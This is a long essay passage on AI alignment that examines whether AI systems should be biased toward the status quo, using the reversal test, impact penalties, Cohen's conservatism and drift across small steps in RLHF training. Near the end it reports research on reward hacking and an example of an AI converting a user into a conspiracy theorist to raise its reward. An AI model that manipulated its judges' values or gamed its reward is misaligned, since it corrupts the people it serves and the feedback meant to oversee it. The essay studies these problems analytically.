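Preferring the status quo isn't always a mistake. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) defines status quo bias neutrally, as a tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo. Designers who anchor an AI to the present give it this bias on purpose, so the question is whether they have a good reason to.

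### The reversal test

The philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to check. They were writing about technologies that would make people more intelligent, but they also apply the test to longer healthy lives. It has three steps:

1. Someone thinks that increasing a quantity, such as the length of healthy life, would make things worse overall.
2. Ask whether decreasing it would make things better.
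3. If the person thinks that a decrease would also be worse, ask why the present amount is better than the amounts on either side of it.

An amount is a local optimum if it is better than both slightly larger and slightly smaller amounts. Usually only a few of the possible amounts are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were among them. Someone who believes it is, but can't explain why, probably has a status quo bias.

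People can pass the test. Bostrom and Ord mention the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement because it gives parents more control over what their children are like. He seems to think parents already have too much control, so he would welcome a change that gave them less.

Suppose an AI loses reward for changing the average length of healthy life in either direction. Hardly anyone thinks that shorter healthy lives would be an improvement, so the designers have to explain why the AI should lose reward for longer ones. They could call the penalty a precaution without claiming that 70 healthy years are better than 71, but then they need a reason for taking precautions against improvement.

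The reversal test is less decisive about very large changes because, as Bostrom and Ord point out, a wide interval is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. The test also requires a quantity that varies continuously, and going from no copied minds to one is a jump.

### Two meanings of "status quo"

In the double reversal test, Bostrom and Ord imagine a poison in the water supply that will cause mild brain damage. Scientists offset the damage with a permanent therapy that raises intelligence, which seems clearly good. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and people will become more intelligent than they were before it arrived. Adding more poison to prevent this would be absurd. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would probably have been good even without the poison, because the consequences would have been much the same.

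The example separates two meanings of "status quo": the present value of a quantity, and whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. An impact penalty can therefore measure change from the starting state or from the state that inaction would produce. Suppose people have 70 healthy years on average, a new virus will reduce this to 60, and a permanent treatment would add 10. If everyone gets the treatment and the virus later disappears, the average will rise to 80. With a large enough penalty, AIs using these two baselines would act as follows.

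| | The virus arrives | The virus disappears after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI anchored to the starting state | Gives the treatment | Shortens lives to 70 years |
| AI anchored to the result of inaction | Withholds the treatment | Leaves lives at 80 years |
| What most people would want | Give the treatment | Leave lives at 80 years |

Neither anchor gives the right answer both times. Designers could switch between the baselines, but they would have to know which answer was right.

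Bostrom and Ord's conclusion is about consequences, and they allow that the two scenarios might differ in other ways, such as whether someone acts or allows something to happen. That difference matters for an AI because lengthening every life without asking would be making a decision on everyone else's behalf, which nobody does when a virus disappears. This is a reason for the AI to ask first, though it doesn't imply that longer lives are worse.

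### Costs, risks and promises

Transition costs can justify keeping an arrangement that isn't the best. In Bostrom and Ord's example, few people doubt that the metric system is superior, but it is unclear whether the United States should switch. They also think making everyone four inches taller could be a net loss, since people would have to replace clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit.

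But people bear these transition losses once, and the benefits can last. If a change causes a loss of 5 and then brings benefits of 1 a year, the benefits make up for the loss after five years. An AI with a starting-state baseline would still lose reward for the change in year six and every year after. A stepwise baseline fits transition losses better because it penalizes the AI only when it makes the change. Neither baseline sets the right penalty by itself, because the size of a physical change may not match how disruptive it is.

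Risk is another reason to keep the status quo, but Bostrom and Ord argue that it applies only when the expected losses from a change are larger than the expected gains, since unknown consequences can be good as well as bad. They imagine a tribe of early hominids debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe couldn't have foreseen literature or music, so it would have underestimated what it stood to gain.

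This reply is weaker when a powerful optimizer chooses the change, because the optimizer's curse means its errors don't cancel out. There is also reason to expect that a large change will be bad if it ignores what people want. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares the future without an AI to a future unrelated to human preferences. In the computer game Minecraft, a player can spend a long time building a city out of blocks. If someone rearranged all the blocks at random, the result would almost certainly contain no city.

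They calculate the difference for a small gridworld with one spot a person wants to be near and another the person wants to avoid. The person has already moved the world close to the good spot and keeps moving it closer. A future unrelated to the person's preferences has an expected value of 0, while the future without an AI has an expected value of about 7.8. Of this, 4.1 comes from the present position and 3.7 from further improvement. An AI that froze the world in its present position would therefore lose almost half the value, but would still do much better than one that moved the world at random.

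Marklund and colleagues assume in their example that people improve the world, and they note that the comparison can come out the other way in contrived cases. They do not claim that the present is the best state available. Their argument is compatible with the reversal test, because a world can be far better than a random one and still have better worlds close by. It supports caution about large, unchecked changes but gives no reason to avoid a well-tested cure.

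Existing plans and promises do set the present world apart from the alternatives, because people made them in this world. They have trained for jobs, bought houses and promised to look after their parents. An AI that made all those jobs pointless overnight would wrong them even if the new world were better for most people. The better reason to protect people's plans is that they still care about them, since what they have already put into them may not be a reason to continue. Nebel lists such sunk costs among the considerations that critics of status quo bias usually regard as irrelevant, though some philosophers disagree.

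Many plans also require change. A patient on a waiting list is counting on a transplant, and a government that has promised clean water breaks its promise if it never lays the pipes. People can also release one another from promises, whereas an AI penalized for changing the world would still lose reward for a change everyone had agreed to. Promises are therefore a reason to respect what people expect and have agreed to, which is different from keeping the world the same.

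### The present as evidence

The present might also deserve protection because people have shaped it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot that can reach its goal by taking a paved path or crossing a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people have probably avoided walking on it, so the robot should too.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. A robot arrives in a room where a person, Alice, has been acting for some time. It considers rewards Alice might have been pursuing, simulates what she would have done under each, and selects the reward that makes the room's current state most probable. It then adds this reward to the one its designers specified.

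For example, suppose a person who doesn't care about a vase would knock it over on half of her trips past it, and a person who cares never would. After ten trips, the vase is about 1,000 times as likely to be intact if the person cares about it as if she doesn't.

They compared the algorithm against two penalties in small gridworlds. One penalty was for any change from the starting state, and the other was relative reachability, which measures how much harder other states have become to reach.

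| Test | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Learning from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Avoid a toy train that moves by itself | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Collect apples without instructions | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Keep a train supplied with batteries without instructions | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Avoid a vase that Alice never went near | Passes | Passes | Fails |

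The robot penalized for any change immediately broke the moving train to keep it in place. The robot that learned from the state of the world did better because it could infer that Alice wanted some changes. When it found apples in a basket, for example, it picked more. But it broke the distant vase, because Alice would have left that vase intact whether or not she cared about it. When the robot was unsure where Alice had started, it considered routes she could have taken past the vase, and it avoided the vase.

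Shah and colleagues describe these tests as a proof of concept. The researchers gave the robot an exact model of how its world worked and chose the features its goals could depend on. They add that the present can suit people for reasons other than their own efforts. People want oxygen in the air, but they didn't put it there, so the algorithm wouldn't learn that they want it.

The method also comes close to making the assumption that the reversal test challenges. Shah and colleagues say that the inferred reward will probably rate the present state as the best possible, because the algorithm assumes that Alice was trying to reach a good state and ended up there. If the algorithm overestimates how long she has been acting, it can conclude that she doesn't care about something that was just hard to get. Two apples in a basket after 100 steps suggest that she doesn't much want apples. By the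 same reasoning, an AI might infer from centuries of malaria that people don't mind it, when they had no way to stop it.

Even if the inference were perfect, it would only supply missing information about what people want, so it couldn't settle a question that people haven't settled themselves. If people have moved the world from below 0 on the number line to 0, they would have done so under either A or B, so the present state is no evidence for one over the other.

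### Does settledness pass the reversal test?

The present is at 0 on the number line. If the line also extends to the left of 0, and A and B both still score outcome x as x, then a small step left is worse under both functions and a small step right is better. The present is therefore not a local optimum, and an AI that loses reward for every step away from 0 fails the reversal test.

At 1, where the settled range ends, a step left is still worse under both functions, but a step right is better under A and worse under B. Someone who says that both steps are bad has sided with B. But someone who says there is no fact about whether the step right is better or worse isn't claiming that 1 is a local optimum, so Bostrom and Ord's version of the test doesn't apply. Nebel restates the test for preferences, and his version does apply to an AI that prefers to stay at 1. The designers can answer that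 the functions agree up to 1 and disagree beyond it, and that this would be just as true if the world were now at 0.3 or 0.9.

The double reversal test gives a similar result. Suppose a drought is about to push the world back by 0.5, an AI permanently offsets this, and the drought later ends. A world that began at 0 is then at 0.5, and both functions rank that above 0, so the AI shouldn't undo its work. A world that began at 1 is then at 1.5. A ranks that above 1 but B ranks it below 1, so the test doesn't settle whether the AI should undo its work.

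This answer is right but incomplete, because the present still matters in two ways. First, a settled range has to contain the present. If A and B also agreed on how to rank all the outcomes from 4 to 5, people living at 4 would have an equally good reason to stay between 4 and 5. The starting point therefore determines which range an AI keeps the world in, though not where in that range it takes the world.

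Second, the people whose judgments help determine which value functions are admissible have lived only in the present world. Their judgments may contain the same status quo bias that made municipal bonds more popular with students who already held them. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that the bias was weaker when people had stronger preferences. It should therefore have little effect on judgments about clean water, and the most effect near the edge of the settled range, where preferences are weakest.

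Economists have suggested that people favor the status quo because their preferences are unsettled. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, attributes this tendency to preferences that don't rank every pair of options, and Gal, in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, to preferences that are fuzzy and ill-defined. If they are right, a student who keeps the bonds may have no preference between the bonds and the shares, and needn't be making a mistake. Researchers who record that choice as a preference for bonds would then be treating an unsettled comparison as settled.

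Designers could reduce the problem by describing two worlds without saying which is the present one, as in the neutral version of the inheritance question. If people's preference for one world disappears when they don't know it is theirs, designers shouldn't treat that preference as a considered judgment. This would work for a choice between two tax systems, but if only one of the worlds had copied minds, people would recognize the other as their own.

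### Disease, animals and slavery

The present contains disease, poverty and animal suffering, and an AI anchored to it has a reason to leave them as they are. Bostrom and Ord suggest asking people who oppose a change whether the opposite change would be better. Almost nobody thinks farms would be better if the animals suffered more, so anyone who opposes reducing their suffering has to explain why the present amount is right. The price of food might be an explanation, but familiarity with the present amount is not.

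Past societies make the objection more serious. In a society where slavery was familiar, an AI penalized for leaving familiar states would have lost reward for ending slavery. A quantilizer that imitated slaveholders would have kept people enslaved. An AI that learned from the state of the world, as Shah and colleagues' robot does, would have inferred from the plantations that people wanted them. In their gridworlds, only Alice has shaped the room, but a society's condition mostly reflects the wishes of whoever had the power to shape it.

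Relying on settled comparisons doesn't automatically solve this problem. If only the slaveholders' judgments counted, the comparison would have been settled in favor of keeping slavery. If the judgments of enslaved people also counted, the value functions would have conflicted, and an AI with inertia would still have left slavery in place. The AI would have ended slavery only if the slaveholders' value function had been inadmissible.

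There is a good case that the acceptance of slavery wasn't a considered judgment, because its defenders often relied on false claims about the people they enslaved, and a judgment that depends on a falsehood isn't a considered one. But to see this, designers living in that society would have had to reject the opinions of its most powerful members, and many designers would have shared those opinions. Present-day designers may be in the same position with animals, who can't object in words and whose interests count only if people's value functions include them.

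### Whose world is familiar?

People also live in very different conditions, so what is familiar varies from person to person. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the customers with reliable service and about 58% of those with cheaper, less reliable service wanted to keep what they had, and fewer than 6% of each group chose the other group's service. An AI anchored to one group's service would have treated the other's as a departure from the familiar.

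Designers could count a condition as familiar if anyone has lived in it. Clean water would then count as familiar even for an AI working in a village that has never had it, but slavery would also count. They could instead require that most people have lived in it, but that rule would have classed universal literacy as unfamiliar when only elites could read.

It also matters whether designers have an AI judge outcomes place by place or for the world as a whole. Many people already live where there is no malaria, so judged place by place, eradicating it makes more places like those people know. But nobody alive has lived in a world without malaria, so eradication is unprecedented for the world as a whole. Judging place by place seems better for malaria, but it could miss changes that matter only when they happen everywhere, such as every town coming to depend on the same AI.

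### Exempting what people agree is bad

Designers could exempt reductions in agreed evils from the anchor, but they have to keep penalizing increases. Suppose a disease has 100 cases, and an AI loses one point for each case above or below that number. The AI then loses 100 points whether it cures everyone or doubles the number of cases. If the designers remove the disease from the penalty entirely, the AI loses nothing for either change. If they penalize only cases above 100, it loses nothing for the cure but still loses 100 points for the doubling. This last penalty passes the reversal test because it doesn't imply that 100 is the best number of cases.

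People can agree that something is bad without accepting every way of ending it. They agree that poverty is bad, for example, but an AI might end it by making a trillion copied minds work for everyone else. The penalty on other changes therefore has to stay in place, and an outcome should be exempt only if the whole outcome is a settled improvement on the present. Like inertia, this rule would still permit some outcomes outside the settled range.

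An exemption also covers only the evils that people have recognized. In a society that accepted slavery, designers would have left it off the list, but they could still have made the anchor restrain only the AI. If people then abolished slavery themselves, an AI with a starting-state baseline would have had a reason to restore it. A stepwise baseline would have led the AI to accept abolition, but it would have done nothing for the people enslaved in the meantime.

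## Does the value of existing things justify the anchor?

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011; not the Cohen who studies pessimistic agents and imitators) defends a bias towards keeping something valuable even when something more valuable could replace it. His argument doesn't depend on transition costs, risks or promises. Suppose a city could replace a fine old theatre with a slightly better one on the same site, at no cost and with no risk. On Cohen's view, the city would still have a reason to keep the old theatre. If he is right, designers who anchor an AI to the present may be protecting something that matters and not just copying a human bias.

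### Cohen's three ideas

Cohen describes two ways to value a thing for more than the amount or kind of value in it. One is to value it as the particular thing it is. In a passage quoted in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021), Cohen imagines someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. That person treats the first statue as a mere container for beauty. The other way is to value a thing for its relation to oneself, as people value their own wedding rings. Cohen adds, more briefly, that people should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to their own aims.

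Cohen's example was All Souls College, Oxford, where he was a professor. According to the *Editor's Preface* to his collection *Finding Oneself in the Other*, he worked out the argument after someone proposed that the college accept outside funding. Others persuaded him to use a fictional college instead, because they feared that critics would mock him for defending an elite institution he belonged to. After his death, the editor put All Souls back. Cohen firmly opposed the politics of Britain's Conservative Party.

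The college can illustrate all three ideas. With more money it might produce more research, but it might no longer be the particular institution that people valued. Its fellows also have a tie to it that they don't have to other colleges, and they might accept its inherited character rather than keep redesigning it. An ordinary optimizer has no bias toward what already exists, so it would replace an old college that scores 10 with a new one that scores 10.1.

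### Can the bias be rational?

Nebel argued in his 2015 paper on status quo bias that Cohen's principle, if true, makes the bias fully rational in some cases. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan destroy Job's children and wealth, and later gives him ten more children and twice as many animals. Job still has reason to wish that his first children had lived. Similarly, people who oppose both raising and lowering human intelligence can answer the reversal test in part by saying that either change might destroy existing ways of life, though the benefits of greater intelligence could matter more.

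The principle makes the right choice depend on history. A city with theatre X has a reason to keep X, but if it had built Y instead, it would have a reason to keep Y. The city never holds both preferences at once, so they need not be inconsistent.

Describing two worlds without telling people which is the present one is meant to remove bias, but if Nebel is right, it can also remove a good reason for preferring the present. Coca-Cola ran into this problem in 1985, when it replaced its drink with a sweeter one that had done better in blind taste tests. Customers objected to losing the original, not to the new taste. Nebel doubts that a soft drink is valuable for its own sake, but a blind comparison of two cathedrals would also hide which one already exists. Designers could ask people to compare the worlds with and without being told which is the present one, then ask why their answers differ.

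### Why keep a thing because it is valuable?

Nebel's later paper is more critical. Nebel agrees that people should care about valuable things and not only about the value in them, but points out that this doesn't show they should keep things that already exist. If someone loses one of Princess Diana's dresses while acquiring another of hers that is just as valuable, it isn't obvious that they have any special reason for regret. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, reports a similar example from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. A painter can care about making particular new paintings, and not about the total value of art, without caring much about preserving old ones.

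Cohen's principle also seems to protect too much. Nobody has a reason to preserve a sandcastle for as long as possible, or to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a better one is available. The principle can also protect the wrong thing after a change. Nebel imagines that All Souls College admits undergraduates, hosts children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock record label, and could then reverse these changes. If the new college has some value of its own, the principle gives a reason to keep it and none to restore the old one. According to Quigley, Cohen accepted that his principle favours new things over lost ones, but saw this as a shortcoming.

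In *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021), O'Brien argues that Cohen's own examples don't favour his principle over ordinary theories of value, but that another example does. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed, and then something destroys it. In the mirrored history, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts forever. The thing exists for the same length of time in both, so anyone who prefers the second history seems to think that destruction is bad in itself. Quigley accepts that some people have this intuition, but doubts that anything so abstract could explain a bias that Cohen attributed to every sane person.

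Ordinary kinds of value may explain much of the bias. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that someone who judges acts by their results can count a thing's historical significance as part of its value. The old theatre might then be better than the new one because generations of actors performed there. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) argues that certain properties of a thing, or the value that rests on them, directly justify conserving it. This account is meant to bypass status quo bias, not defend it. If either explanation is right, an AI with a good enough description of what people value would need no extra bias towards existing things.

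Scheffler's reason depends instead on people's attitudes. He argues that valuing something involves attachment, and that people can be attached only to things they are acquainted with, which must already exist. So the theatre's audience can't yet value a replacement theatre in the same way. Nebel objects that this leaves out valuable things that nobody values, such as remote planets. In his view, people have reason to preserve a thing when they should care about it for its own sake and being preserved is good for it. People are the clearest case, but he is inclined to include ecosystems and works of art.

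Quigley relies on attachment too, but extends it to things of little value in themselves. People become attached to the things that make up their lives, and losing them is painful. He defends this attachment with Cohen's idea of accepting the given. Someone who is always ready to leave a spouse for a slightly better one will probably be less content than someone who loves the spouse they have. Attachment also fades gradually after a loss, which would explain why people want to restore a college that changed last week more than one that changed centuries ago.

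| Source of the reason to preserve | Does it protect a beautiful planet that nobody cares about? | Does it favour restoring a recently changed college? |
|---|---|---|
| The thing's value (Cohen) | Yes | No |
| People's valuing of it (Scheffler) | No | Yes, on Quigley's modified version |
| What is good for the thing (Nebel) | Only if things can be good or bad for a planet | Disputed |
| People's attachment to it (Quigley) | No | Yes, but less as time passes |

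These differences would matter for an AI that could take planets apart. On Quigley's account, it would have more reason to spare a shabby park bench that people love than a magnificent planet no one has seen.

The political philosopher Michael Oakeshott suggests a reason that concerns how people live more than any particular thing. McPherson's *Existential Conservatism* quotes his description of conservatives as people inclined to enjoy what is available instead of looking for something else. McPherson adds that people who measure the world against an ideal future will always find it disappointing, while those who appreciate what is good in it can feel at home. He still favours removing threats to human life. This reason seems to apply more to how often an AI changes things than to where it ends up. Rebuilding a town once would be much less of a problem than rebuilding it every year, when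 residents might never feel at home even if each version was better than the last.

### Does Cohen's view oppose human enhancement?

In a 2013 paper on Cohen and human enhancement, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu suspected that Cohen's principle is an example of status quo bias. Cohen had tried to avoid this charge by noting that Bostrom and Ord's reversal test concerns the value of consequences, whereas he denied that only consequences matter. Nebel shares the suspicion and thinks Cohen's reply fails. If people have a reason to preserve something, a world in which they preserve it may be better in that respect, so the principle affects the value of consequences too. But Nebel doesn't think this makes the bias irrational.

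Even if the principle is correct, it gives no general reason to oppose enhancement. A drug that improves someone's memory doesn't replace the person, and it need not destroy anything valuable. A treatment that prevents memory from declining with age preserves something valuable. The principle counts against enhancement when it would destroy something valuable, such as a way of life that depends on people's present abilities, or when new and more capable people would replace existing ones. A large enough benefit might justify the first kind of loss.

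Cohen's idea of accepting the given seems harder to reconcile with enhancement. Nebel connects it with Sandel's worry that an assault on the given will make people appreciate life less. But people once had to accept many infections that doctors can now cure, and few would call those cures a mistake. Anyone who uses this idea against enhancement therefore has to explain which limits people should accept.

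### What would an optimizer have to protect?

Cohen's principle applies to particular people, practices and places, not to the state of the world as a whole. An AI might burn a painting and then build an atom-for-atom replica. If its description of the world records only where the atoms are, an impact penalty that compares the world before and after will be zero, even though the original painting is gone. To protect the original, the AI would have to keep track of which object is which. The principle also gives no reason to penalize building a theatre on an empty plot or eradicating malaria, because neither need destroy anything valuable.

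Sometimes good and bad things are hard to separate. Nebel mentions Cohen's example of ancient Egypt, which had both slavery and the pyramids. He thinks that in most such cases ending injustice matters more than preserving what is valuable, though people may still have reason to regret the loss. He also warns that people can use the principle to excuse keeping the status quo too often.

An AI's designers have to decide how much the reason to preserve something counts. Suppose the old theatre is worth 10 and the new one would be worth 12. If the bias adds 3 to the old theatre's score, the AI keeps it, and if the bias adds only 1, the AI replaces it. A hospital worth 30 would justify demolition in either case. Cohen declined to give a weight, comparing his kind of philosophy to choosing a cake's ingredients but not their proportions. Harry Brighouse (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, replied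 that how much one value counts against another is also a philosophical question.

The weight itself may be unsettled. If some admissible value functions add 1 and others add 3, some will rank replacing the theatre higher and others will rank keeping it higher, even though they don't differ on the quality of either building. If they all add more than 2, keeping the theatre is settled as better. Designers could therefore include Cohen's reason in the value functions, provided these score an outcome's history as well as its final state. It would then be one of the things people value rather than a separate rule for staying near the present.

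The table compares Cohen's principle with a rule that keeps an AI's outcomes within the range where human values are settled. The comparison assumes that the value functions score each outcome without giving existing things extra weight.

| Plan | Does Cohen's principle count against it? | Does the settled-range rule block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Demolish a fine old town to house computers running a million copied minds | Yes | Yes |
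| Run the same copied minds in a disused warehouse | No | Yes |
| Replace a fine old theatre with a slightly better one | Yes | No |

Cohen's principle counts against the plan for the old town because the plan would destroy the town, and the settled-range rule blocks it because people have no settled view of what the copied minds are worth. In the warehouse case nothing valuable is lost, so only the settled-range rule applies. In the theatre case only Cohen's principle applies, and it gives a reason to keep the old building even though everyone agrees that the new one would be better.

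Cohen's principle therefore can't justify keeping an AI inside the settled range. It supports the narrower constraint that an AI shouldn't destroy valuable things merely to replace them with slightly better ones. This constraint might even protect copied minds once they exist. If a copied mind is valuable, there is a reason not to delete it to make room for a better one, however unfamiliar a world with copied minds is.

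### Preserving practices when everything else changes

In 2025, two alignment researchers with conservative beliefs applied a related idea to AI and society. They describe conservatives as people who generally want to keep social rules as they are. In their view, most plans for AI alignment aim to remove disagreement and discomfort, and would also remove limits that give life meaning. They compare this to raising children, where no parent can easily bring back the rule against smartphones once most ten-year-olds have them. They want AI to help communities maintain their norms and manage their disputes without eliminating conflict.

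Their proposal protects more than Cohen's does. They say conservatives treat existing rules as legitimate until someone shows that they are harmful, whereas Cohen's principle covers only things that are valuable. A pointless dress code could therefore qualify under their standard but not under Cohen's. They also criticize Coherent Extrapolated Volition for assuming that people's values will converge. One reader answered that Yudkowsky designed it to do fairly well even if those values don't converge.

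Another reader objected that existing norms wouldn't survive very powerful AI. People might still want to keep them, but those who kept them would lose resources to competitors who adapted. The reader saw only a few ways to avoid this: strong AI might not arrive soon, progress might be slow and carefully regulated, or a single power might enforce the old norms everywhere, which is probably not what conservatives want. One of the researchers agreed that the present course of AI development wouldn't preserve people's values, but said they were asking what kind of future to want and hadn't claimed to know how to reach it.

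That reply is fair, but the objection is still a problem for anyone who wants an AI to preserve valuable practices. An AI could follow a rule against destroying a village school and still teach children so well at home that the school closes for lack of pupils. To keep the school open, the AI would have to teach them worse or stop families from leaving. Cohen's principle gives a reason to save the school, but it doesn't authorize an AI to overrule the families.

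## Can many small cautious steps lead into unsettled territory?

An AI could cause the village school to close without breaking its rule, because the school loses families one at a time. Any rule that judges each change separately has this weakness. *Drift* is a large total change made up of steps that are each small enough to be allowed.

### Thirty steps on the number line

On the number line, the present is at 0, value functions A and B agree up to 1, and beyond 1 A keeps rising while B falls. Suppose an AI that maximizes A is allowed to move the world by at most 0.1 per step, measured from where the previous step ended. After thirty steps the world is at 3, which B ranks below the present. If the designers instead forbid the AI to move the world more than 1 from its original state, it stops at 1. But choosing that limit, like choosing a penalty's weight, requires knowing where the settled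 range ends.

Some penalties encourage small steps. If the AI loses reward equal to the square of each move's length, a single jump to 3 reduces its reward by 9, while thirty moves of 0.1 reduce it by 0.01 each, or 0.3 in total. Halving the length of the moves halves the total. A squared penalty measured from the original state could make the AI stop at 1, but one measured from the latest state, as with a per-action baseline, mostly makes the AI go slowly.

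The total distance also depends on the direction of the moves. Thirty moves of 0.1 in random directions would typically leave the world only about 0.55 from where it started, because many of them cancel out. An optimizer's moves all go in the same direction, so they add up to 3.

A test of agreement works better. If both functions must rank each new outcome above the current one, the AI stops at 1, because B ranks 1.1 below 1. Small steps help here, since an AI that could jump might go straight from 0 to 1.9. The test has to compare each new outcome with the current state, because an AI that only had to improve on the original state could reach 1.9 in nineteen steps. A limit on distance, by contrast, should be measured from the original state.

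This protection lasts only as long as A and B stay the same. Suppose the designers measure people's values again after each step, and people get used to what they have. When the world reaches 0.5, the point where the functions diverge is at 1. If that point then stays 0.5 ahead of the world, the test never blocks anything, and the AI reaches 3 in thirty steps. No step looks doubtful to the people who approve it, but one of the value functions that fitted the people at 0 ranks the world at 3 below the world at 0. Even if people adapt only partly, so that the point starts at 1 and moves two-thirds as far as the world does, the AI still reaches 3.

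### Heaps, dials and pills

Philosophers call a version of this problem the sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing grains one at a time eventually leaves no heap. The usual practical answer is to stipulate a line. A legal voting age of 18, for example, avoids arguments about whether one more day matters, even though nobody matures overnight. Designers could likewise stipulate a limit of 1, even if the settled range has a blurred edge.

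In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn described a self-torturer who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. The dial runs from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting, which makes no difference he can feel, and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. Accepting seems sensible every week. Yet at the highest settings he is in such pain that he would give back all the money to return to 0. Quinn argues that he should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more turn will look like a gain then.

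The self-torturer's values never change, so comparing his situation with the start would give him some warning. But if that were his only test, he could go on until the pain almost cancelled out the money, just as an AI that only has to improve on the original state can go on to 1.9. To find the best place to stop before he passes it, he has to compare settings that are far apart.

Scott Alexander's example in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* is harder, because the person making the comparison changes. Gandhi would refuse a pill that turned him into a murderer, even for $1 million. But he might accept $1 million for a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder, and he might judge that five such pills are safe. After those five, he is only 95% as reluctant as he was, and dropping to 90% doesn't sound so bad to him. If each version of him accepts another 5% drop, he eventually becomes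 a murderer.

Alexander suggests that Gandhi swear to stop at five pills and give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. This turns an arbitrary number into a fence. The later Gandhi would rather make the promise at 90%, so he must stand to lose a lot by breaking the first one.

Small steps can also weaken people's ability to object without changing their values. In another of Alexander's examples, fifty-one religions each have 1% of a country's population, and the other 49% are atheists who hate religion. The Zoroastrians don't mind when the government bans the Taoists, the Sikhs and the Jains. But after those three bans, the remaining religions have only 48%, so the atheists outnumber them and can ban whomever they like. An AI that gradually took over a country's courts and power grid could weaken people in a similar way, even if their values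 stayed the same.

### Moving the anchor in training

Developers of language models make a small-scale version of this choice when they use a divergence penalty to keep a model close to a reference policy. They can leave the reference policy fixed or move it forward as the model changes. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains that the penalty may come to dominate the training objective as training goes on, so that the model stops improving. The researchers therefore periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the model. They call this a reset, although it doesn't return the reference policy to an earlier state.

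In principle, frequent resets cancel the penalty. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first, one scores a point higher, and the penalty's weight β is 10. The formula for the best policy under this penalty implies that one full round of training makes the better-scoring answer e^0.1, or about 1.1, times as likely as the other. After 50 rounds with a reset between rounds, it is e^5, or about 148, times as likely. The developers could have reached the same policy in one round with a β of 0.2.

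Adding up the divergence from each round wouldn't show how far the model had moved from its starting point. Suppose a policy picks a number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Moving the centre of the curve by m produces a divergence of m²/2 nats. Thirty moves of 0.1 in the same direction produce 0.005 nats each, or 0.15 in total, but the last policy is 4.5 nats from the first.

Many small steps can still work better than training against a fixed reference policy. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six. With a fixed reference, a standard training method makes that answer exponentially rare even as the average reward rises, then takes exponentially many steps to recover. A fixed penalty for moving away from the reference can't prevent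 this, because any penalty weak enough to let the model reach the best policy also allows the initial decline. With a strong penalty and repeated resets of the reference, each round makes a small, safe improvement, and together the rounds reach the best policy. The proof treats the reward as the real goal. If the reward is only a proxy, the same reasoning implies that a model kept close to its reference in every round can still reach the proxy's maximum.

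Experiments on moving the anchor have often gone well. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) modified three methods that train on a fixed set of comparisons between answers. They either blended some of the model into the reference policy at every step or replaced the reference policy at regular intervals. On a summarizing task with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, this raised win rates by 8.4% to 15%, depending on the method. At the same distance from the starting policy, models with a moving anchor also scored higher for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. The researchers conclude that leaving the starting policy isn't bad in itself. However, their judge, GPT-4, and their training data stayed the same as the models moved.

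*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* offers an explanation. It reports that resets led models to regions where the reward model is more accurate and the reward is flatter, meaning that small changes to the model make little difference to its score. True quality shouldn't jump between two similar answers, so a sharp peak in the score is often a mistake. But the paper doesn't show that this approach avoids regions where the reward is flat but wrong. On the number line, A rises just as smoothly beyond 1 as before it, so an AI couldn't tell from A's shape that B had begun to fall.

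*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports the clearest failure, in a study of repeated rounds of learning from feedback. In each round, a 410-million-parameter model answered 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter model stood in for human judges, and a much smaller reward model learned from the larger model's choices. The answering model then trained on the new reward for 6,000 steps. The researchers ran four rounds, usually repeating the full sequence for a total of eight runs, and compared three starting points for each round.

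| Start of each round | What happened to the score from the simulated judges |
|---|---|
| The original policy | The most reliable gains, though restarting limits how far they can go |
| A blend of the latest policy and that policy's own starting point | Steady improvement on average, but no rescue for the worst runs |
| The latest policy | No recovery after the second round, and an average no higher than zero in rounds three and four |

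New feedback therefore didn't repair a policy that had already gone wrong, even though the reward models improved from round to round. Keeping the feedback from every round helped most, and gains shrank after the third round. Together with the results on moving reference policies, this suggests that moving the reference policy does the most damage when it carries old mistakes forward. Developers can avoid that by going back to a saved copy of the original policy, but they can't restore the world to an earlier state in the same way.

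### When the AI changes its judges

The simulated judges in these experiments never changed their minds. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when an AI can alter the values by which people judge it. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first one and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. The total becomes positive at the third theory, so an AI that maximizes the sum of Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least that far ahead.

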